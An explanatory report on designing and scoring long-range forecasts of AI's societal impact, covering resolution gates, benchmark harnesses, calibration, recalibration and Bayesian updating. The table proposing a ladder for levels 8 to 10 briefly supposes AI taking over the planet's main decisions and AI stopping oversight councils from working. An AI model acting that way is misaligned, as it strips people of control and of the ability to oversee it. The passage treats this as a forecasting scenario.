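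Other forecasting questions would treat OpenAI's proof differently. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the proof to be published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal, with no two-year wait, but the AI must also have worked independently. In June 2026, the median forecast of its 17 participants was December 2035. Quanta Magazine describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, while the Estonian commentator Kristjan Port writes in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* that the mathematicians coordinated the process without shaping the content. Whether the proof counts could depend on which description the question's resolver accepts.

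Mantic's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* accepts either a peer-reviewed paper or an "officially accepted Clay Institute submission". Nobody can satisfy the second option, because the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* rule out direct submissions. Whoever writes a gate should first check that the named source produces the evidence the gate requires.

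### One model, two scores

Naming a source isn't enough if the source measures the same thing in two ways. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI systems can work out how to act in unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave OpenAI's model scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

The difference lies in the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what the model can see and remember. The lower score comes from a standard harness that doesn't depend on which company built the model. The higher score comes from a harness that uses memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

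Suppose a gate had required "at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026, as reported by the ARC Prize Foundation". Both "Yes" and "No" would be defensible, because the two scores fall on either side of 90%. A forecaster who knew both scores in advance would still have had to answer about 50%, because she couldn't know which one the resolver would use.

The standard harness, which the foundation treats as the like-for-like measure, is better for comparing models. The other harness may be more relevant to a forecast of AI's impact, since customers will use whatever software makes a model work best. Either can be used in a gate if the surveyor specifies in advance the harness, the version of the test, the number of attempts and the maximum cost.

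### Why did "weakly general AI" move further away?

Metaculus users also forecast when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. Their median date moved later between 2025 and July 2026, when it was 23 August 2028, even though scores on many benchmarks rose sharply over the same period. The question dates from 2020, and a single system has to do four things:

- pass a text-only Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize, by convincing judges that it is human
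- score at least 90% on a test of everyday reasoning about ambiguous sentences
- match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

Current systems may well be able to do most of this, but hardly anyone has a reason to prove it. The Loebner Prize contest last took place in 2019. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations, but the format differed from the Loebner Prize's. Developers train their models on much of the internet, which contains far more than ten old SAT exams, so the most capable models may be ineligible. Progress on newer benchmarks does little to make any of this evidence arrive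 sooner.

The old requirements explain why the date is still in the future. They were the same in 2025, so they can't explain on their own why it moved, but they could when combined with the passage of time. If there is always a 28% chance that somebody will pass all four tests within the next year, the median date is always about 25 months away, as it was in July 2026, and it gets a year later for every year that nobody passes them.

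Forecasters may instead have become more sceptical about AI, or different people may have answered. Metaculus could find out by asking the same users whether any existing system would pass if somebody ran all four tests. If most said yes, the requirement to run the tests would be making the forecast date later, but if most said no, they would doubt the systems' capabilities, perhaps on the video game.

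### Microsoft and OpenAI replace a gate with a date

Deciding whether a level has been reached is hardest when one side profits from the answer. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, which OpenAI's own board would decide. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until then. This gave the decision to an impartial panel, but the companies' announcement included neither a threshold for AGI nor a procedure for choosing the experts.

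The companies amended the agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now run through 2030 whatever its technology achieves, subject to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products lasts until 2032. With billions of dollars at stake, the companies chose to end the payments on a fixed date rather than when AGI is judged to have been reached.

### Strict gates or councils?

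A surveyor can avoid listing the evidence in advance by appointing a *resolution council*, a small group that studies the evidence available at the deadline and gives its best judgment. Metaculus has a similar option for its more demanding question about the first "general AI system", whose median forecast in July 2026 was October 2032. The tests include assembling a model car, but the question's author and two AI experts can also resolve it by majority vote. LEAP uses a larger panel for questions without reliable data, whose members estimate the true value on the resolution date.

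A council can recognise evidence that nobody foresaw, so it should miss fewer real changes than a strict gate, but it may also accept weak evidence more readily. Suppose that when AI has reached a level, the strict gate from the earlier example gives a "Yes" 60% of the time and a council does so 85% of the time. When AI has not reached the level, the gate gives a false "Yes" 3% of the time and the council 10%.

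| Chance that AI reaches the level | Wrong resolutions, strict gate | Wrong resolutions, council |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 17.8% | 12.0% |
| 22% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 6.7% | 10.5% |

With these illustrative figures, the council is more accurate for levels with more than about a 22% chance of being reached, and the strict gate is more accurate for less likely ones. When a level is unlikely, most errors are false alarms, and the strict gate produces fewer of them.

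Forecasters also need to know how a council judges impact. Before anyone forecasts, the surveyor could have the council's members rate past technologies, such as the internet and the smartphone, and publish the ratings and their reasons. If the council puts the smartphone at level 8, forecasters will expect it to rate AI generously too. The council's membership will probably change before 2040, so new members should rate the same technologies. Large differences from the original ratings would show that the standard had drifted.

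### A ladder for levels 8, 9 and 10

The TRS question could combine both approaches. In the design below, AI must reach a level by the end of 2040, and evidence counts if it appears by the end of 2042. The thresholds are proposals, and the reporting chances are illustrative.

| | Level 8 or higher | Level 9 or higher | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named source | Statistical offices of the ten largest economies | World Bank | Written findings of a nine-member council |
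| Threshold | AI does or assists half of all working hours in at least six of them | World output per person grows by at least 6% a year over five years | A change comparable to the rise of humans, such as AI taking over the main decisions about the planet's future |
| Judge | None needed | Five of nine council members agree that AI was the main cause | Seven of nine members agree |
| Fallback source | Large independent surveys of workers | International Monetary Fund | A second council, named in advance |
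| Default | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached, unless AI has stopped both councils from working |
| Belief, from the example distribution | 70% | 35% | 11% |
| Chance of a timely report if reached | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| Chance of a false report if not | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Forecast of the gate | 64.5% | 27.6% | 6.4% |

The council must meet stricter requirements for higher levels, because false alarms matter more for improbable outcomes. Passing a higher gate must also count as passing the lower ones. Otherwise a catastrophe that destroyed the world economy could pass the gate for level 10 but fail the one for level 9. Other kinds of upheaval would not show up in growth figures either, so the council should be able to recognise level 9 on different evidence if seven members agree.

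The gates for levels 8 and 9 only approximate what people mean by those levels. AI could assist half of all working hours without disrupting society much, as spreadsheets arguably did in many offices. Forecasters should count such cases when they estimate the chance of a false report.

The last row of the table could mislead a government considering the £1 billion emergency capacity against level 10. The project breaks even if the chance of level 10 is just under 7%. The forecaster believes the chance is 11%, but a minister who took the 6.4% in the table to be the chance would reject the project. FRI should therefore publish the beliefs next to the gated forecasts, but score only the gated forecasts.

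## How can calibration be checked for an outcome that happens once?

The TRS question will have only one outcome. Forecasters are calibrated if their probabilities match how often events happen, and one outcome isn't enough to measure that. If AI reaches level 10, a forecast of 11% could have been much too low or exactly right. Checking calibration therefore requires testing the same kinds of forecasters on other questions and judging whether the results apply to this one.

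### Three kinds of calibration

*Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a check of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. Fifteen of the forecasts gave a chance of rain between 40 and 49%, and it rained on eight of those occasions, or 53%. A graph that compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies is called a *reliability diagram*.

With more than two outcomes, calibration can mean three different things. Suppose a forecaster has given TRS distributions for several hundred technologies.

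- Her *top choice* is calibrated if, whenever she gives her most likely level 35%, that level occurs 35% of the time.
- *Each level* is calibrated if, for example, level 10 occurs in 11% of the cases where she gave it 11%, and the same holds for every other level and probability.
- Her *whole distribution* is calibrated if, among all the cases where she gave exactly the same six probabilities, the six levels occur in those proportions.

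Checking only the level a forecaster thinks most likely is the weakest test. Suppose she gives three levels probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% on 100 occasions, and they occur 50, 10 and 40 times. Her top choice is perfectly calibrated, but the third level occurs four times as often as she predicted. Checking each level separately would reveal this, but it can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose she gives level 10 an 11% chance for both medical and military technologies, and it occurs for 5% of the medical technologies and 17% of an equal number of military ones. Level 10 passes because it occurs 11% of the time overall. Comparing whole distributions would reveal the error, as long as her probabilities for other levels differ between the two groups.

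In the example distribution, the top choice is level 8, so checking top-choice calibration does not test the 11% on level 10. Whole distributions are too hard to test, because forecasters rarely give the same six numbers twice. A practical compromise is to group similar forecasts and check each exceedance probability separately.

### Calibrated but uninformative

A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, notes that anyone who always forecasts the long-run frequency of an event will be calibrated. To separate calibration from knowledge, we can split the average squared error on yes-or-no questions (half the Brier score) into three parts:

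average squared error = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

*Miscalibration* is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the frequencies that followed them. *Discrimination* is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall frequency, so it is large if the forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. *Uncertainty* is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus itself, and is the same for everybody. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) credits the split to Allan Murphy's work of 1973. (Murphy called discrimination "resolution", which has nothing to do with resolving a question.)

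Suppose 100 technologies fall into two groups of 50, and 30 of them reach level 8 or higher, 25 in the first group and five in the second.

| | Forecast for first group | Forecast for second group | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Ben | 50% | 10% | 0 | 0.040 | 0.170 |
| Clara | 80% | 10% | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.215 |

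Anna and Ben are both calibrated, but only Ben can tell the groups apart. Clara can tell them apart just as well as Ben, but her exaggeration hurts her score more than her knowledge helps it, so she finishes behind Anna. Her forecasts are the *sharpest*, meaning they put the most probability on one answer. Sharpness describes only the forecasts, so it can reflect either knowledge or overconfidence.

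Bröcker shows that every strictly proper score can be split in the same way, for any finite number of outcomes. A surveyor could therefore split the log scores of six-level forecasts this way, given enough resolved questions.

### How many questions does a test need?

If a forecaster gives 50 independent events a 10% chance each, about five should occur. The standard deviation of that number is

√(50 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 2.1.

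Suppose a surveyor checks 50 events to which a forecaster gave a 10% chance each, and ten occur. That is 2.4 standard deviations more than the five expected. A calibrated forecaster would see ten or more only about one time in 40, so we would have good reason to doubt her calibration. But the test is weak. If the events really have a 20% chance, ten or more will occur only 56% of the time, so the surveyor will miss her error 44% of the time. To catch it 95% of the time with the same false-alarm rate, the surveyor would need about 155 events.

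Questions about AI are also not independent. One better training method can raise the scores on mathematics, programming and reading tests together. If every pair of events has a correlation of r, then n events provide about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 50 events are worth 8.5. Ten occurrences instead of five would then be only one standard deviation too many, which is unremarkable. Adding questions doesn't help much, because with this correlation even a million questions would be worth no more than ten independent ones.

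Checking forecasts across many subjects avoids some of this problem. Researchers compared forecasts on about one million resolved questions from four platforms with the outcomes, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). The forecasts generally matched the observed frequencies, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Forecasts can therefore be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on the subject a minister cares about.

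### What one outcome can show

A single outcome can help us choose between two forecasters. Suppose one gave level 10 an 11% chance and the other gave it 1%. If level 10 occurs, that outcome favours the first forecaster by 11 to 1, the ratio of their probabilities. Someone who had considered them equally likely to be the better forecaster should now be 92% confident that the first is better. Someone who had favoured the second by 20 to 1 should still favour it, but only by 20 to 11.

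If level 10 doesn't occur, the likelihood ratio in favor of the forecaster who gave it 1% over the one who gave it 11% is only 99 to 89, or about 1.1 to 1. Most outcomes in 2040 would therefore provide little evidence about which forecast for level 10 was better.

The comparison also can't show that either forecaster was calibrated, because both forecasts would be far too low if the true chance was 60%. A surveyor can multiply such ratios over several questions, but only if each forecast takes account of the earlier outcomes. Otherwise one surprise about AI, reflected in five benchmarks, would count five times.

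### The record on AI benchmarks

The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) 2022 tournament on existential risks also included questions about the near future. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which FRI released in September 2025, covers the 38 questions that resolved by the middle of that year. Four of them concerned AI performance on MATH, the general knowledge test MMLU, the reading test QuALITY, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities forecasters gave to the results that occurred, taken from FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

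| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A low average doesn't prove that the forecasters were miscalibrated. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who reports the example distribution will give the level that occurs only 24% on average, because the probability is spread over six levels. But if the figures in the table are the chances of a result at least as good as the actual one, a calibrated forecaster should average about 50% over many questions. On that reading, both groups were much too cautious about AI, the superforecasters more so.

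How surprising this is depends on how closely the four results are linked. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four happened, and the experts' probabilities about 1 in 500. If an Olympiad gold guaranteed the other three, the chances would be 2.3% and 8.6%.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based partly on conversations with people at FRI, describes two explanations for the misses of 2022 to 2026, when forecasts about AI were too low. Some experts see the misses as one large correlated error, of the kind good forecasters sometimes make, and expect the bias to fade. Others suspect that the usual method, starting from historical frequencies and adjusting slightly, works badly for AI. Which explanation is right matters for recalibration, because only the second implies that forecasts will continue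 to be too low.

Forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies other than AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but machines removed only 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend.

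Forecasters can become better calibrated with experience. Sarma and colleagues report that machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year of the tests of benchmark forecasts that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, while superforecasters still underestimated progress.

### LEAP's first results

LEAP's panelists knew about many of these misses, but at least one of their early benchmark forecasts was again too low. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher.

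The miss is smaller than it looks because the set contained only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment. A score of 33% means five correct answers, and 14% means about two. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would get five or more right about 5% of the time. But the question counts the best score on any set, so forecasters should have allowed for some luck.

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that AI systems complete with 80% success. The best value at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a value of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

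The experts' figure of 3.4 hours implied a doubling about every seven months. METR's earlier results had shown the length of tasks doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, the horizon would have grown from 1.5 hours to over six by the end of the year. The final figure may depend on which tasks FRI counts, because METR has since added much longer ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say in the full title of METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

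Of these two results, only the LiveCodeBench Pro score is above the experts' median so far. METR's value in May was slightly below the median for its question, with more than seven months left for the record to rise. One result above the median is weak evidence of miscalibration, since half of all outcomes should be above a calibrated forecaster's median. The 25th and 75th percentiles that LEAP collects allow a better test. Over many questions, about half of the outcomes should fall between them, a quarter below and a quarter above. LEAP's FrontierMath question will be harder to use for this, because FRI may have to resolve it on the uncorrected problems.

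### Do benchmark forecasts tell us about society?

Past forecasts of benchmark scores suggest that forecasters underestimate AI's capabilities, so their forecasts of its impact might be too low as well. But a system that scores well on tests changes society only if people can use it for real work and choose to do so.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate how well AI handles real research tasks. He cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicted. METR's update also included tasks that need judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If benchmarks overstate practical usefulness, a forecaster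 could underestimate benchmark scores and still correctly predict AI's impact on society.

FRI compared its tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero and not statistically significant, so the most accurate forecasters didn't clearly favour either side of the debate. FRI concludes that short-term accuracy is so far only limited evidence about whose long-term estimates to believe.

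Evidence about long-range accuracy is scarce, partly because old forecasts are often too vague to check, as the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence available. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock, now FRI's chief scientist, asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last outcomes became known in 2022.

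The researchers measured the chance that a forecaster had given a higher probability to a country that later went nuclear than to one that didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For the 25-year forecasts, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists. Forecasts about borders were less accurate, with scores of 0.86 even at five years, and specialists had no advantage on them.

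These results are impressive for such distant forecasts, but they measure discrimination (how well forecasters separated cases where the event happened from cases where it didn't), not calibration. A forecaster who gave 90% to every country that went nuclear and 80% to every other country would get a perfect discrimination score of 1, even though 80% is far too high for the countries that didn't. The study also used slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Tetlock and colleagues note that it was easy to judge Pakistan a greater risk than Ireland, and they list small samples, a flawed probability scale and a rushed schedule among the study's weaknesses. There is no set of comparable AIs to rank, and AI changes much faster than borders do.

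Their study does suggest a check that needs no outcome. If an event has the same chance f each year, independently of earlier years, its chance over T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

With this formula, a 3% annual chance of AI reaching level 9 or higher gives 35% over the 14 years from 2027 to 2040, the same as in the example distribution. A panelist who answers 35% for 2040 but considers 10% a year reasonable contradicts herself, because 10% a year implies 77%. The annual chance could rise or fall over time, so a surveyor should ask panelists about several periods. A forecast that passes this check is coherent, though it could still be wrong.

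### Could AI forecasters do better?

AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people. On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The columnist Tim Harford reports in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟* that superforecasters score 68.9 on ForecastBench, FRI's continuously updated test, while the best AI forecaster scores 68.8 and ordinary people score 62.8.

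In Metaculus's own comparison, the ten best bots trailed a team of ten professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by only 0.26 in summer 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calls the latest gap far from statistically significant. That doesn't prove the two teams are equal. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, likewise explains that the parity FRI announced in July means "statistically indistinguishable". (He works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters.)

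AI forecasters, like human ones, seem to underestimate AI progress. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, according to Astral Codex Ten. OpenAI announced its proof of one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September. FRI's researchers found that telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't fix the problem, because it just raises all its estimates without working out the consequences.

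AI forecasters could help with the sample problem. Their developers can restrict them to information from before a certain date and test them on thousands of past events, as long as nothing in their training reveals the answers. FRI is also testing them on Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can replay the same position many times and compare the whole distribution of outcomes with a single forecast. Nobody can replay AI's impact on society, and no AI forecaster yet has a track record spanning 15 years.

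### Should FRI correct its panelists' forecasts?

*Recalibration* means adjusting forecasts to remove errors found in earlier ones. If Clara's "80%" events occur half of the time, we can replace her next 80% with 50%, and her average squared error should fall from 0.215 to Ben's 0.170. Silva Filho and colleagues describe many ways of fitting such corrections for machine-learning systems. These methods rely on the new forecasts being made in much the same setting as the old ones. The surveyor should fit the correction on separate data. A badly chosen correction can also make calibrated forecasts worse.

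For the TRS question, the correction would depend heavily on very little data. Suppose we treat the benchmark averages as the chances of a result at least as good as the actual one, and correct them to 50%. Raising the experts' 24.6% to 50% requires tripling the odds. Applied to the example distribution, this would raise the probability of level 9 or higher from 35% to 62%, and that of level 10 from 11% to 27%. Raising the superforecasters' 9.7% to 50% requires multiplying the odds by nine, which would raise their probability of level 10 from 8.5% to 46%. The correction would therefore reverse which group considers level 10 more likely.

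Four linked benchmark results can't justify changes of this size. They come from a different panel, four years earlier, and concern test scores rather than AI's impact. LEAP's panelists have also raised their TRS forecasts since 2025, perhaps partly because of these same misses, so a correction could count the misses twice.

Recalibration is easier to justify for LEAP's short-term benchmark questions. FRI could fit a modest correction to the questions that resolve at the end of 2026 and announce it before testing it on the 2027 questions. It should publish the original forecasts too, so readers can see whether the correction helped.

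For the TRS question, FRI should keep the forecasts unadjusted and show how much a plausible correction would matter. Tripling the odds raises the probability of level 10 to 27%, while the earlier correction for underconfident averages lowers it to 8%, so even the direction of the correction is uncertain. But the £1 billion emergency capacity breaks even at a probability of just under 7%, so a minister could approve it at 8%, 11% or 27% without deciding which figure is right.

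## How far should probabilities move when evidence arrives slowly?

A panelist who held the example distribution in spring 2026 has more than 14 years to revise it before the deadline. Very little of the news she reads in that time will settle which level AI reaches. Most will make some levels slightly more probable and others slightly less, and she has to decide how far each item should move her probabilities.

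### Updating six levels at once

*Bayes' rule* answers this for a forecaster who can state her *likelihoods*, meaning how probable the evidence would be if AI were heading for each level. She multiplies the probability of each level by its likelihood, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 100%:

new probability = old probability × likelihood ÷ sum of all six products

Suppose the evidence is an official report, by the end of 2028, that AI assists a third of all working hours in the United States. She thinks she would see such a report 10% of the time if AI were heading for level 5, and 70% of the time if it were heading for level 10. (All the likelihoods are illustrative.)

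| Level | Before | Likelihood | Product | If the report appears | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5% | 3.2% |
| 6 | 8% | 0.2 | 1.6 | 3.6% | 11.4% |
| 7 | 20% | 0.3 | 6.0 | 13.7% | 25.0% |
| 8 | 35% | 0.4 | 14.0 | 31.9% | 37.4% |
| 9 | 24% | 0.6 | 14.4 | 32.8% | 17.1% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.7 | 7.7 | 17.5% | 5.9% |
| Total | 100% | | 43.9 | 100% | 100% |
| Mean level | 8.04 | | | 8.46 | 7.71 |

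If the report appears, level 9 becomes slightly more probable than level 8, and the probability of level 9 or higher rises from 35% to 50%. The products add up to 43.9, so her overall probability that the report appears is 43.9%. Levels with a likelihood above that gain probability, and the others lose it. Level 8's likelihood is just below 43.9%, so it loses only three points.

The update depends only on the ratios between the likelihoods. If all six were half as large, the report would be more surprising but the new distribution would be the same. An event that is equally likely at every level therefore shouldn't change the forecast, even if it gets a lot of news coverage.

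The likelihood for level 9 is the share of worlds heading for level 9 in which the report would have appeared by 2028. It is easy to confuse this with how probable level 9 seems after reading the report.

### Reports that repeat each other

A week later, a consulting firm announces that AI assists a third of working hours. If the panelist applies the same likelihoods again, her probability for level 9 or higher rises from 50% to 64%, and a third such announcement raises it to 76%. But the firm may have taken its figure from the official report. In that case, given the report, the announcement was equally probable at every level, and she should stay at 50%.

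The rule for related evidence is to ask how probable the second report is at each level, *given the first*. A separate survey that used similar methods would probably agree with the official one whatever level AI's impact will reach. If the chance of agreement rises by only five points per level, from 60% at level 5 to 85% at level 10, then agreement raises the probability of level 9 or higher from 50% to 53%.

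Treating related evidence as independent is a worse mistake for improbable outcomes. In Neyman's example, there are several tests for a disease that 0.1% of people have. A positive result is ten times as likely for people who have the disease as for people who don't. One positive result raises the probability of disease to about 1%. A second, independent one would raise it to about 9%, but if the second test always makes the same errors as the first, the probability stays at about 1%. Similarly, ten benchmark scores published with one new model are evidence about only that model, so a forecaster shouldn't count them as if they came from ten models.

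### When nothing happens

Not seeing an event is also evidence, if the event would have been noticeable. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that an event will happen within five years, and thinks it has the same chance of happening each year if it hasn't happened already. Her chance of five years without the event is 70%, so her chance of four years without it is 0.70^(4/5), or 75.2%. If the first year passes without the event, her forecast for the original deadline should therefore fall to 24.8%. It should fall to 19.3% after two years without the event, 13.3% after three and 6.9% after four.

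This adjustment is often worth making. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed a tournament in which volunteers forecast world politics between 2011 and 2015. About 73% of the questions depended on timing and ended with no change, so people who lowered their forecasts as the deadline approached usually became more accurate.

Most of the fall comes from having less time left. The forecaster's probability for the *next* five years is still 30%, unless she also learned something about the rate from the quiet year. Suppose she wasn't sure of the rate and had considered a 50% and a 10% chance over five years equally likely. The quiet year makes the slower rate a little more probable, so her forecast for the original deadline falls to 24.3% instead of 24.8%, and her forecast for the next five years falls from 30% to 28.8%.

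Silence should lower a forecast much less, or not at all, in several situations:

- Nobody would have heard yet. If there is only a 40% chance that an event in the first year would have become public by the end of it, the forecast falls to 28.0%. If the news always takes more than a year, it stays at 30%.
- The event was never likely to come early. If the rate doubles every year, the first quiet year lowers the forecast only to 29.2%. A forecaster who expected nothing until the fourth year should not move.
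- Those who know have stopped publishing. Silence from an AI company may then be just as probable after a breakthrough as without one.

The second exception matters most for the TRS. An impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution would build up over years. In 2029, a world that will reach level 9 in 2039 may look much like one that never will, so the absence of level 9 by then is weak evidence. Treating level 9 or higher as a sudden event with a constant rate would overstate that evidence, lowering the probability from 35% to 29% if it did not occur from 2027 to 2029. The absence of an expected early sign is stronger evidence. In the table, the missing report on working hours lowers the probability of level 9 or higher to 23%.

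### Why she can't plan to change her mind

Before 2028 the panelist can already calculate both of her possible future forecasts. She has a 43.9% chance of moving to a mean level of 8.46 and a 56.1% chance of moving to 7.71, and the average is

0.439 × 8.46 + 0.561 × 7.71 = 8.04,

which is where she is now. This is true for any evidence and any likelihoods. If she expected the average to be 8.3, she would already have reasons to believe 8.3 and should move there today. Mathematicians call a series with this property a *martingale*.

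The rule applies to the average change, so a forecaster can still know which direction her forecast will most likely move. In the five-year example, the forecast has a 93.1% chance of dropping to 24.8% after a year and a 6.9% chance of jumping to 100%, which averages 30%. A forecast that drifts down month after month can therefore be rational. Someone who gives level 8 or higher a 70% chance should also think her forecast is more likely to end up above 70% than below it, because she expects to be right.

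Researchers have turned the rule into a test for AI systems. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures how well a language model's initial belief predicts which way that belief will move. A model that becomes more confident whenever it started out confident is reinforcing its own view instead of learning. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies this test to AI agents, along with a second test that economists developed for people.

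### Movement and uncertainty

The second check comes from the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. A rational person who keeps changing her mind must be learning something, so on average she should also be growing more certain. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, they define

- *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in p
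- *uncertainty* as p × (1 − p), which is highest at 50%
- *uncertainty reduction* as the uncertainty at the start minus the uncertainty at the end.

For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals expected uncertainty reduction, whatever kind of evidence she receives. The proof takes one line of algebra. If her forecast goes from p to r, movement minus uncertainty reduction is

(2p − 1) × (p − r).

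She knows the first bracket in advance, and the second must average zero because her forecasts are a martingale. The difference is positive when she moves back towards 50%, so the test detects people who repeatedly become confident and then lose that confidence.

Here are a panelist's forecasts of level 9 or higher at five reviews.

| Review | Forecast | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
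| 1 | 35% | – | 0.2275 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.0225 | 0.2500 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.0400 | 0.2100 |
| 4 | 45% | 0.0225 | 0.2475 |
| 5 | 40% | 0.0025 | 0.2400 |

After four changes to her forecast, her movement is 0.0875. Her uncertainty has risen slightly since she began, so the reduction is −0.0125 and her excess movement is 0.10.

That proves almost nothing, even though it looks bad, because a rational person can receive contradictory evidence. For a series that starts at 50% and runs until the answer is known, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.07, and their calculations suggest that the true limit is nearer 1.31. Reaching even 1.31 would take 33 swings of 20 points each. A single series also can never prove that a forecaster moved too little. Suppose a forecaster gives a politician even odds of reaching an election without a fatal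 gaffe. She should raise her forecast by a tiny amount every day that passes without one, and if the politician wins, she will have reached certainty with hardly any movement.

The test needs many series. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 593,218 forecasts about 291 events, made by 3,408 forecasters from the same tournament, and found that movement exceeded uncertainty reduction by 20%. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, those with a lot of excess movement in the first half of a year also tended to have a lot in the second half (a correlation of 0.71). The test can't detect every error, because a person who reacts sensibly to evidence but misunderstands what she is forecasting will pass.

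### What can one revision show?

LEAP's experts raised their mean TRS level by 0.20 between summer 2025 and spring 2026, and its superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39. We can check whether these changes are plausible using Augenblick and Rabin's result that the squared changes in a rational person's mean should add up, on average, to the variance of her initial distribution. The example distribution has a variance of 1.38. If evidence arrives evenly until the end of 2040, nine months should account for about 5% of that variance, or 0.07, so a typical change is 0.26 of a level. If half of the variance is disagreement between panelists, as it is across LEAP's early questions, the typical change for one person is about 0.18. The experts' rise is therefore ordinary, and the superforecasters' is rather large.

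Individual panelists moved much more than the panel averages did. Since 26% of the Forecasting Research Institute's repeat participants moved by more than one level, the average squared change must be at least 0.26, roughly four times what a steady flow of evidence would justify. Much of this is probably noise. Random variation of about 0.6 of a level in each answer would produce changes of this size, which seems possible when people read the scale differently from one year to the next. Noise mostly averages out across the panel, which is another reason to trust the panel's movement more than any one member's.

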